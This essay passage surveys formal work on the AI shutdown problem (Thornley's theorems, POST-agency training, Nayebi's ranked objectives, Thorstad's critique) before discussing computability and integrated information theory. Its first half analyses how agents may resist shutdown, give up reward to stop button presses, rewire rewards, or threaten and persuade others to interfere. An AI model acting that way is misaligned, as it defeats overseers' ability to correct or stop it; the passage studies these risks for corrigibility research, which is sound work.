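Some later researchers think the narrower problem of getting an agent to switch goals on command has a solution. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an agent that must shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise do its job competently. If the agent adds a score for shutting down to a score for its task, the value of shutting down can't depend on whether anyone wants the agent to shut down. We can make the score depend on the instruction, but a valuable enough task can still outweigh obeying,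 as when obeying is worth 1,000 points and the task is worth 1,001.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so the agent compares its options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. They argue that this solves the three-part problem. Obedience alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent could follow every instruction and still prefer to hear "carry on", which would give it a reason to influence the person giving the instructions. The ranking has to cover that kind of influence too.

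### Thornley's theorems

The three-part version of the problem comes from *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024). This version leaves out successors and requires only that the agent pursue its goals competently, which is weaker than requiring it to maximise Uₙ. Soares and his colleagues had considered only agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley wanted to know which features of an agent cause the problem, so that designers could try removing them.

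In his setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices change the chance of a press, say to 50, 10 or 90 percent, and nothing else. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories. The agent "prefers" one lottery to another in the sense that it acts as if it did, and it never picks an option when it prefers another that is available. His first theorem has six assumptions:

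- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** if two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them.
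- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between things the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity:** the agent's preferences are transitive, as Arrow required a group's ranking to be.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

The theorem is that an agent that prefers what happens without a press to what happens after one will reliably try to prevent a press. If its preference is the other way round, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof goes roughly like this:

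1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats each action as a lottery between what follows a press and what follows no press.
2. What follows a press is the same after all three actions, except that the trajectories record different attempts to influence the button. By the two indifference assumptions, the agent doesn't care about this difference. The same is true of what follows no press.
3. The three actions therefore differ only in the chances they give. If the agent prefers no press, then by Better Chances it prefers a 90 percent chance of no press to a 50 or 10 percent chance. Transitivity connects this to the actions themselves, so the agent chooses prevention.

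An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that this lack of preference must be rare if the agent also satisfies Completeness, which requires that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent might find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefer more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short one to 2 in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs.

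The third theorem is about how much an agent will give up to stop people from shutting it down. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether it shuts down now or runs for one more step and finds nothing. Then it prefers finding nothing at first and 101 facts later to finding 50 facts and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to stop people from pressing the button. The theorem replaces most of the earlier assumptions with Completeness and the condition that only the amount achieved at each step and the time of shutdown matter to the agent. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent has to be patient to be useful.

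Thornley uses the theorems to look for a solution to the shutdown problem, and he doesn't conclude that it is unsolvable. Any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one assumption of each theorem that would otherwise apply to it. He therefore asks, for each assumption, whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would keep the agent from interfering with the button. He finds no assumption for which both answers are clearly yes. An agent that violates Backward Induction, for example, can't think even one step ahead. Armstrong's utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, but it has the drawbacks that Soares and his colleagues found.

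Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button seems more natural, but the agent might learn only not to block people's access to it. It could then still build a decoy button, make threats or persuade others to interfere on its behalf. Or it might dislike all these things, but too weakly to resist an unusually good opportunity. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

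### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Completeness looked like a more promising condition to drop. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A fact-finder that satisfies POST prefers 5 facts to 4 if the trajectories are equally long, but has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. It therefore has no preference in any of the 36 pairs above.

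This lack of preference differs from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one, an extra fact in the long one would make the agent prefer it. An agent that satisfies POST still prefers neither, however many facts we add. This gap in its preferences violates Completeness.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probability of each trajectory length as fixed. It acts as a person might who was certain that nothing they did could affect when they would die. Suppose someone may press the button at noon, and otherwise the agent runs until evening:

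| | Facts if it stops at noon | Facts if it stops in the evening | Chance of running until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the work | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Disable the button first | 3 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary agent expects 7 facts from working and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 from disabling the button, so it disables the button. An agent with Neutrality+ uses the same odds for both options. At 50 percent, it compares 7 facts from working with 6 from disabling the button, so it works. It would make the same choice at any other fixed odds, because disabling the button yields one fact fewer no matter when the agent stops.

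To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs*, develop the approach further. Part of the testing takes place in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Two scores measure success. With L for the length of the game and C for the number of coins, they are

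Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / (the most coins an agent can expect in a game of length l).

Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible length. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always does as well as possible for the length it ends up with. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 2. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 2 coins. A neutral agent chooses the length at random and averages 1.5. Both score 1 for usefulness, because each does its best for whichever length it gets. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100, and raising the prize further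 would increase the loss without limit.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they'll be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The comparison is a little unfair, because here the designers want the agent to ignore its influence on how long it runs. An agent that would do a lot to collect 99 extra coins by running longer would also do a lot to keep people away from the button. But sometimes we'd want an agent to keep itself running. If running out of power counts as the end of a trajectory, a neutral robot won't go out of its way to recharge its battery. Thorstad says Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, and reads them as accepting some loss of performance in return for safety.

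### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to all five of the original conditions. He starts with an impossibility result about agents that receive a reward at each step and maximise the expected total, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its value, for some γ between 0 and 1. The result concerns environments with three features:

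- an action OFF, after which every reward is 0
- an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward
- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that the reward function scores as positive.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make such an agent meet all five conditions in every environment of this kind. For example, if genuine rewards are at most 1, REWIRE gives 3 and γ is 0.9, then honest work is worth at most 10, REWIRE is worth 30 and OFF is worth nothing, so the agent rewires its reward and abandons its task. The agent will also go through a catastrophic state if a very valuable resource lies beyond it.

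The result depends heavily on these stipulations. REWIRE is better than everything else by definition, so wherever the agent can reach REWIRE, the task condition fails. The argument that the agent also breaks the ban on prevention is less convincing, because OFF is something the agent does to itself, and preferring not to switch itself off isn't the same as stopping a person from pressing a button. The ban on provocation even requires some of that reluctance. Fixing the reward after shutdown at 0 also excludes adjustable corrections like Armstrong's.

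Nayebi then offers a design that does meet formal versions of the conditions in a particular game. In each round, the assistant can act at once without permission, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. It has five objectives, from most to least important:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** 0 if the chance that the off switch works stays the same, and less if it changes.
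3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
5. **Task:** the ordinary value of the work, between −B and B.

The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights α₁ to α₅ must get smaller down the list and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|,

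where c is the mildest caution penalty that isn't zero. If B is 1 and c is −0.1, weights of 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. An assistant that waits but lies, causes the largest side effects and fails at its task scores 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10. One that doesn't wait can score at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, however well it does everything else. So it always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then does it consider the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round this satisfies every condition except the one on successors, which doesn't apply to a single round. The price is that a person has to approve every action.

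Nayebi says this avoids his impossibility result because the gaps between the weights let the safety objectives dominate the task. But the assistant still maximises a single number, the sum of the five scores. The setting seems to matter more, because the game has no action like REWIRE that could replace later rewards with something larger than the formula allows.

In games with many rounds, Nayebi puts an upper limit on the probability that the assistant ever acts without permission, lies or causes side effects, even if it has learned its objectives imperfectly. This requires certain safety margins to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward possible in one round. He notes that if γ is 1/2 or more, no choice of weights makes the margins large enough, and designers would also have to cap the rewards.

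Without a cap, the three margins together require even more impatience than that. M is more than 4α₄, since it includes the four largest weights, while the margin for caution is less than α₄. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/9. Such an agent weights a reward in the next round less than a ninth as much as a reward now. Thornley also considered impatient agents and found them easier to keep from interfering but less useful.

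Nayebi stipulates that any agent the assistant creates inherits its five objectives. His theorem therefore doesn't show that the assistant would choose to build obedient successors, because it can't build any other kind. In the building-site example, the stipulation would help only if the machinery's software counted as a new agent and received the same objectives.

He also considers what happens if someone tampers with the agent and overwrites those objectives. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions. This is because we could write an agent that breaks them if and only if some other program eventually stops running, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. But it is feasible to check whether an agent breaks the conditions within a limited number of steps.

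The first version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls the design "implementable". The February 2026 version instead calls it the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and adds that it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. It also proves that an agent can meet the conditions and still do harm. For example, if the person approves everything, an obedient agent carries out an action worth −2 even when shutting down is worth −1.

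### Thorstad's shorter list

Thorstad asks what the shutdown problem contributes to arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He thinks those arguments need a shorter list. In circumstances where its actions would lead to such a catastrophe, an agent should

1. shut down if someone asks it to
2. not try to prevent such requests

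and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

A shutdown request needn't involve a button. The list also omits the ban on causing shutdown requests, because Thorstad doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage people to shut it down when it is about to cause a catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the original wording, which would forbid an agent to warn its operators that something has gone badly wrong and ask them to turn it off. But dropping the condition also permits an agent to do harm to get itself shut down, which is what Soares and his colleagues feared. Designers could allow honest warnings and forbid the agent to provoke requests through harm or deceit, but they would then have to define deceit, and the model with the button was meant to avoid definitions of that kind.

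Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's assumptions for the sake of argument, but he doubts that the first theorem applies once someone has asked the agent to shut down. His dog, for example, generally prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Thorstad therefore adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

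A request can change what the agent believes. Suppose that it values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 0, and that an urgent request convinces it that carrying on has a 1 percent chance of leading to an outcome worth −10,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1. Thornley's theorem still holds, but it implies that the agent will try to get itself shut down. An agent may also care about respecting people's wishes, in which case it would no longer be indifferent between ignoring a request and obeying it. This violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

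This works only if the agent's utility function also gives the outcome a low score. The agent that drugs people to maximise their satisfaction might learn from a shutdown request that its programmers object, but the request wouldn't show that the drugs don't satisfy people. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to defend the assumption that agents will be this confused about human preferences, or this unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning. He doesn't think this assumption follows from the difficulty of making agents that always do what we want.

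Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published in 2023. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the situations the agent met during training. Suppose the agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or move to other states, including one it can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, then for every reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the state it can keep returning to gives another that doesn't. With nine states it can keep returning to, the chance that it favours shutting down is at most about one in ten. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems generalise from what they have learned, just as someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely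 to steal an albino snake, even if they've never seen one.

Thorstad and the designers of corrigible agents are partly answering different questions. To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, we need to know what goals agents will probably have, and Thorstad is right that we can't learn this from any of these theorems. Soares and his colleagues wanted a safeguard for the case where the programmers have got the goals wrong. An agent that shuts down because it shares our view of what would be terrible doesn't provide that safeguard, since it won't obey if they got that part of its goals wrong.

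The successor condition matters in both cases because an agent that shuts down on request can still leave other systems running. Thornley and Thorstad leave it out of their versions of the problem, and Nayebi assumes it. None of them describes an agent that would choose not to build disobedient machines even if they took fewer resources to build than obedient ones.

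## Judging whether what meets the conditions is what was wanted

An agent could meet every formal condition for a shutdown button and still not be what people wanted. Nayebi's obedient agent, for example, carries out a harmful action if the person in charge approves it. No theorem can settle whether such an agent should be called "corrigible", because a proof only connects exact statements, and the idea people started with isn't one. If they state that idea exactly and prove that it agrees with their conditions, they still have to judge whether the statement matches what they meant.

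People who propose a definition can still have good evidence that it captures the concept they wanted. Getting clear cases right is evidence, which is why Tarski tested definitions of truth with Convention T. It also helps if people who start from different ideas arrive at definitions that pick out the same things. Sometimes a researcher can analyse the informal concept so closely that the exact conditions become hard to deny. Logicians had all three kinds of evidence for their definition of computability, which is probably the method's greatest success.

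### Gödel's doubts about Church's definition

We can show that a problem has a mechanical method of solution by producing one, as schoolteachers do for long division, but to show that it has none we need an exact account of what all the possible methods could do. Around the beginning of 1934, Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, suggested such an account, in which the functions people can calculate mechanically are those definable in the λ-calculus, his notation for building functions out of other functions.

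According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, Gödel lectured at Princeton that spring and was sceptical of Church's proposal. In November 1935 Church wrote to his former student Stephen Kleene that Gödel had called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had replied that if Gödel offered any better definition, Church would prove that his own already covered it. Gödel's only idea at the time was to leave calculability undefined, state axioms for its generally accepted properties, and see what followed from them.

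Gödel introduced another class of functions in his lectures, the general recursive functions, though he didn't at first present them as an account of calculability. Each is defined by a set of equations, from which fixed rules of substitution give exactly one value for each input. For example, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 define addition. Kleene soon proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones. In 1936 Alan Turing described simple imaginary machines that compute the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions a person can calculate mechanically.

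One argument for the thesis is that nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years. This is stronger evidence because an earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions Gödel used in 1931, did have counterexamples. The definitions of these functions limit in advance how often each step repeats. We can list the definitions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate g(n) by finding the nth definition, applying it to n and adding 1, but g differs from every function on the list.

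The same trick doesn't work on Turing's machines, because some of them never finish. If machine number k calculated g, its answer for k would have to be one more than itself, so machine k never finishes when its input is k. The argument would work if we first removed every machine that sometimes fails to finish, but no Turing machine can identify them all. Kleene later recalled that he had tried to refute Church's proposal in this way and became a supporter overnight.

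Another argument is that such different definitions agree. This shows that the class of functions doesn't depend on the choice of notation, but the definitions could all leave out the same thing. For instance, the primitive recursive functions are also the functions that can be computed in a simple programming language where the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts, so these two definitions agree even though both are too narrow.

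Gödel added a further kind of stability in 1936. He remarked that if we calculate functions by searching for proofs of their values in a formal system, moving to a stronger system never adds new functions, provided the system contains arithmetic and is consistent. But the argument assumes that a recursive procedure can list the system's proofs, and someone who doubts the thesis that every mechanical procedure is recursive can doubt this too. Zach reports that Gödel apparently accepted the thesis only because of Turing's work.

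### Turing's human calculator and Sieg's axioms

Turing asked what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. He argued that they can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. They can also take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, we can't tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without counting or ticking off the digits. The person also has only finitely many relevant states of mind, for much the same reason that the symbols are finite. For readers who object to talk of minds, Turing replaced the state of mind with a written note. After each step, the person could leave a note that says how to continue, go away, and forget everything.

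Adding two long numbers shows how little this requires. In each column, the person looks at two digits and remembers whether to carry a 1. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 situations, and for each one a fixed rule determines which digit to write and whether to carry a 1. Even if the numbers have a million digits, the person needs nothing else except to know when to stop.

The philosopher Wilfried Sieg has turned this analysis into the kind of axioms Gödel had suggested. They rest on two conditions:

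- **Boundedness:** there is a fixed finite limit to how many different configurations of symbols a calculator can recognise at a glance, and to how many internal states they can be in.
- **Locality:** a calculator can change only the symbols they are looking at, and can shift their attention only a limited distance at each step.

What the calculator sees and their internal state must also together determine the next step. Sieg makes these conditions precise by representing each stage of a calculation as a finite structure, with a rule that replaces one small pattern in it with another. By his representation theorem, a Turing machine can simulate anything that satisfies the axioms. Turing machines also satisfy the axioms, so the axioms allow exactly the functions that Turing machines compute.

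Sieg concedes that it still takes some understanding to recognise that a person who calculates by fixed rules satisfies the axioms. But this is much easier to judge than Church's original proposal. A being that could read infinitely many digits at a glance could tell at once whether a decimal ever contains a 7, and nobody would call that calculating step by step. Boundedness therefore seems to belong to the concept, whereas it was never obvious that λ-definability did.

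In the 1970s, Gödel argued that a mind develops as it works, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This doubt matters less for Turing's calculator, who only follows rules fixed in advance, than it would if the thesis were about everything a mathematician can discover. The locality condition also excludes machines that change many places at once. Robin Gandy gave separate principles for such machines in 1980, and Sieg has recast them as axioms. Turing machines can simulate these machines too.

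### Kreisel's squeezing argument

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel published an argument about validity that shows how mathematics and informal judgment can work together. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) notes that Kreisel's argument still plays a part in debates about logical consequence. Informally, an argument is valid if its form alone guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, whatever the argument is about. Under the exact definition, an argument is valid if it holds in every model, where a model is a set of objects together with an interpretation of the words.

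These might not be the same thing. No set contains all sets, so no model contains everything that a set theorist talks about. Perhaps some argument holds in every model but fails when "everything" really means everything. For first-order logic, Kreisel ruled this out in three steps:

1. If an argument has a proof by the standard rules, it is valid. We can see this by checking the rules one at a time.
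2. If an argument is valid, it holds in every model, since a model where it failed would be a counterexample.
3. If an argument holds in every model, it has a proof. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

Informal validity lies between two exact notions, and the theorem shows that those two cover the same arguments, so informal validity must cover them too. Only the third step is mathematical. The other two are judgments about an informal concept, but each is far easier to accept than an unsupported claim that validity and truth in all models coincide.

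We can arrange the case for the Church–Turing thesis in the same way. A person with enough paper and patience can do whatever a Turing machine does. Whatever a person calculates mechanically satisfies boundedness and locality. By Sieg's theorem, a Turing machine can do anything that satisfies those conditions, so all three descriptions cover the same calculations. The second step depends on the appeal to understanding that Sieg concedes.

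Such an argument needs an exact condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal concept, another that is clearly necessary, and a proof that whatever meets the second also meets the first. Few concepts allow this. Every adult over two metres is tall and no adult under one and a half metres is, but some adults are between those heights, so the proof can't be given. The method also fails for second-order logic, which generalises about properties as well as objects, because no system of checkable rules proves everything that holds in all of its standard models.

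Even for first-order logic, the argument covers only validity that comes from form. "The ball is red, so it is coloured" seems valid to many people, but it fails in a model that interprets "red" as "round" and "coloured" as "heavy". Someone who counts it as valid will reject Kreisel's second step, for the reason Frege gave against Hilbert. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes raise another difficulty using Aristotle's syllogisms, which can be modelled with more than one system of mathematical structures. Anyone using models as the outer boundary first needs criteria for deciding which structures are adequate.

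### Integrated information theory

Nobody has an argument like this for consciousness, although one prominent theory also begins with axioms. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. He and his colleagues try to identify the properties that every possible experience must have, and from these work out what a physical system needs in order to be conscious. The current version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), begins with the fact that experience exists and adds five axioms. Each has a matching requirement, or "postulate", about the system's cause–effect power, meaning its ability to be affected and to produce effects.

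| Axiom | What it says about experience | What the physical system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | Have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this specific one | Be in a specific state that picks out a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | It is a whole, not several separate experiences | Do this as a whole that nobody can divide without loss |
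| Exclusion | It is definite, containing neither less nor more than it does | Consist of a definite set of units, the one that is hardest to divide |
| Composition | It has a structure of distinctions and relations | Contain subsets with their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

Suppose two lamps each copy the other's last state. If we know the current state of both, we can predict their next state with certainty. If we cut the connections and let each lamp follow a coin toss instead, the chance of that next state falls to one in four. The pair is therefore integrated. If each lamp had copied only itself, separating them would have made no difference.

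The quantity φ measures the loss from the cut that matters least, on the ground that a system is only as unified as its weakest point. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φ counts as conscious. To describe its experience, Albantakis and colleagues work out the causes and effects of each subset of its units, called distinctions, and the overlaps among them, called relations. The φ values of the distinctions and relations add up to Φ, the quantity of consciousness. The calculation grows very quickly with the number of units, and five two-state units can have up to 31 distinctions and more than two billion relations.

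In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), the philosopher Tim Bayne argues that an axiom in Tononi's sense must be self-evidently true of every possible experience and must also rule something out. He finds that each of the five axioms fails one test or the other, depending on how we read it. On a weak reading of the information axiom, each experience is the particular way it is, but that is true of every object too. On a stronger reading, seeing a white screen requires the ability to see red, green and countless other images, but people with achromatopsia lose colour vision and still see light and dark.

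His objections to the other axioms are similar. We can hear birdsong and feel a dull ache in our calves without the two forming a unified picture. A glimpse of a tiger may not include a definite number of stripes. And if something as simple as a light sensor has a little consciousness, as Tononi had suggested, it's hard to see why its experience must have any structure.

Tononi and his colleagues have described the status of the axioms in different ways. In 2014, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* called them truths that "cannot be doubted". A year later, Tononi and Christof Koch wrote in *Consciousness* that it remained open whether the five axioms were valid, complete and independent. Albantakis and colleagues consider the list complete because they can conceive of experiences that lack a sense of self, space, time or any other candidate for a further axiom.

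Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, give the fullest recent defence, arguing that an experience lacking any one of the five properties is inconceivable. They say that if we try to imagine a flash and a bang as independent parts of one experience, we end up with a "flashbang", which is a whole, and that if we try to imagine an experience that isn't this one, it will just be that one. This makes the axioms safer, but it doesn't answer Bayne, because the second argument applies equally well to objects such as toasters. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are sympathetic to IIT and don't contest its axioms, but even they say that exclusion isn't obvious from introspection and call it a reasonable assumption.

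### From experience to physics

Bayne also complained that nobody had made clear how the postulates relate to the axioms. Some wording in the IIT literature suggests that the postulates are deduced from the axioms. He found it far more plausible to treat them as an explanation of the axioms, but said someone would then have to show that they explain the axioms better than rival accounts do. Albantakis and colleagues now describe the step from axioms to postulates as "inference to a good explanation", and list what makes an explanation good, including scope, simplicity and testable predictions. This answers what kind of step it is, but an explanation can be good in these ways without being better than its rivals.

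For exclusion, the step from axiom to postulate adds a lot. The axiom is that an experience has definite contents, while the postulate selects the set of units with the highest φ. A rule that selected the smallest integrated set could be just as definite. To get from the axiom to the postulate, Tononi and Boly use a separate principle, "what exists is what exists the most". They also assume that the physical world has a finite number of smallest units, which change in discrete steps. We can't find this principle or these assumptions by examining our own experience.

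The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that exclusion also conflicts with intrinsicality. If someone connected a conscious system to a larger one with a higher φ, the smaller system would stop being conscious in its own right, so its consciousness depends on what lies outside it. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality means only that consciousness doesn't depend on an observer's point of view, a weaker reading of the axiom that removes the contradiction.

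The claim that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness is harder to defend than the claim that they are necessary. Albantakis and colleagues argue that no further physical property is required because no further property is essential to experience. But even a complete list of what all experiences have in common describes only cases where there is an experience, so a physical system might match the list without having an experience.

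### What IIT counts as conscious

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, can have as high a Φ as we like if it is large enough, even if every gate is inactive. Aaronson took this as a refutation of Tononi's theory, but Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

Barrett and colleagues offer a milder reply, that the grid's experience would never change and would resemble an empty space, without even a sense of time. They propose replacing Φ with several measures, such as its average over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. The grid would score highly only on the first. This makes the result less startling, but it gives up the claim by Albantakis and colleagues that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues admit that a grid with any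 consciousness may still seem a problem.

They also accept that IIT implies a form of panpsychism, in which all matter belongs to some system with at least a trace of experience. They reply that most, and perhaps all, metaphysical accounts of consciousness look implausible on close inspection, and they suggest calling the smallest traces "proto-consciousness". Renaming these traces doesn't show whether the theory is right that they exist, though it may reassure people who worry about the moral status of things like gravel.

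A more basic difficulty is that nobody can yet say what Φ is for a brain. The formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present one. Suppose a lamp always stays on for two steps. If it's on now, we can't tell whether it will be on next without knowing whether it was on before. Brains behave like this at the scales scientists usually model, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is undefined for them. Albantakis and colleagues say their measures satisfy the postulates uniquely, but according to Barrett and colleagues, anyone who repairs the formulas would still have to prove that no other algorithm fits the axioms.

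The best experimental evidence for IIT comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and recording the electrical response. The response is more varied and spreads further when people are awake than when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, and doctors have used this to assess patients with brain injuries. The test is valuable and probably wouldn't exist without IIT. But Barrett and colleagues stress that such measures are stand-ins for Φ rather than approximations to it, that they reflect at most two of the axioms, and that the results also fit rival theories.

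These disputes became public in September 2023, when critics posted a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The New York Times (2025) reports their complaints that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious, and that a much-publicised experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that IIT has decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work behind it, and that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view of the mind as a kind of computation.

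A theory can be scientific and still define the wrong thing. Logicians could test definitions of computability on thousands of functions that everyone agreed people could calculate. People agree that waking adults are conscious and dreamless sleepers are not, but IIT's most distinctive claims are about grids, plants and computers, and nobody has an independent way to check those claims. Its supporters can always say that our intuitions about grids are worthless, but then agreement with those intuitions couldn't have supported the theory either.

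### Signs of an inadequate list

If something useless meets every condition on a list, the list may have left out the reason people wanted the thing. An easy way to check is to look for the most trivial thing that passes. For example, an agent that shuts itself down as soon as anyone switches it on satisfies the first four conditions for a shutdown button, because it obeys, leaves the button alone and builds nothing. Only the condition about doing its task excludes it.

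Conditions can also admit things that are useful but unintended. Some logicians have written axioms for algorithms in general, which require an algorithm to proceed in steps and examine only a limited amount at each step. These axioms alone allow a procedure whose basic operations include "look up whether this program ever finishes", which no Turing machine can work out for every program. To characterise computability, the logicians had to add a condition that limits the basic operations to ordinary ones.

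But sometimes people should keep the definition and change their expectations. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a curve that met the exact definition of continuity but had no definite slope at any point. Many mathematicians had assumed that a continuous curve must be smooth except at isolated points. They kept the definition because it gave the right answers about familiar curves and they needed it to prove theorems. Tononi asks people to treat the conscious grid the same way, but IIT doesn't yet have that kind of independent support.

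It is also a bad sign if small changes in wording change the answer. Computability doesn't have this problem, because a Turing machine with more symbols, several tapes or a two-dimensional sheet of paper still computes the same functions. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues report that when researchers tried several stand-ins for Φ on simple models, the same adjustment often raised some measures and lowered others. Sensitivity isn't always a fault, since Nash's bargaining solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's differ by one axiom and there is a case for each. But it does mean someone has to argue for the exact wording.

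Even computability depends on one choice, the notation for numbers. Suppose we numbered all programs and added a star to the numeral of each program that eventually finishes. A machine could then tell whether a given program finishes by looking for the star. We can exclude this notation by requiring that a machine be able to write the next numeral after any given one, since no machine could work out which numerals get stars.
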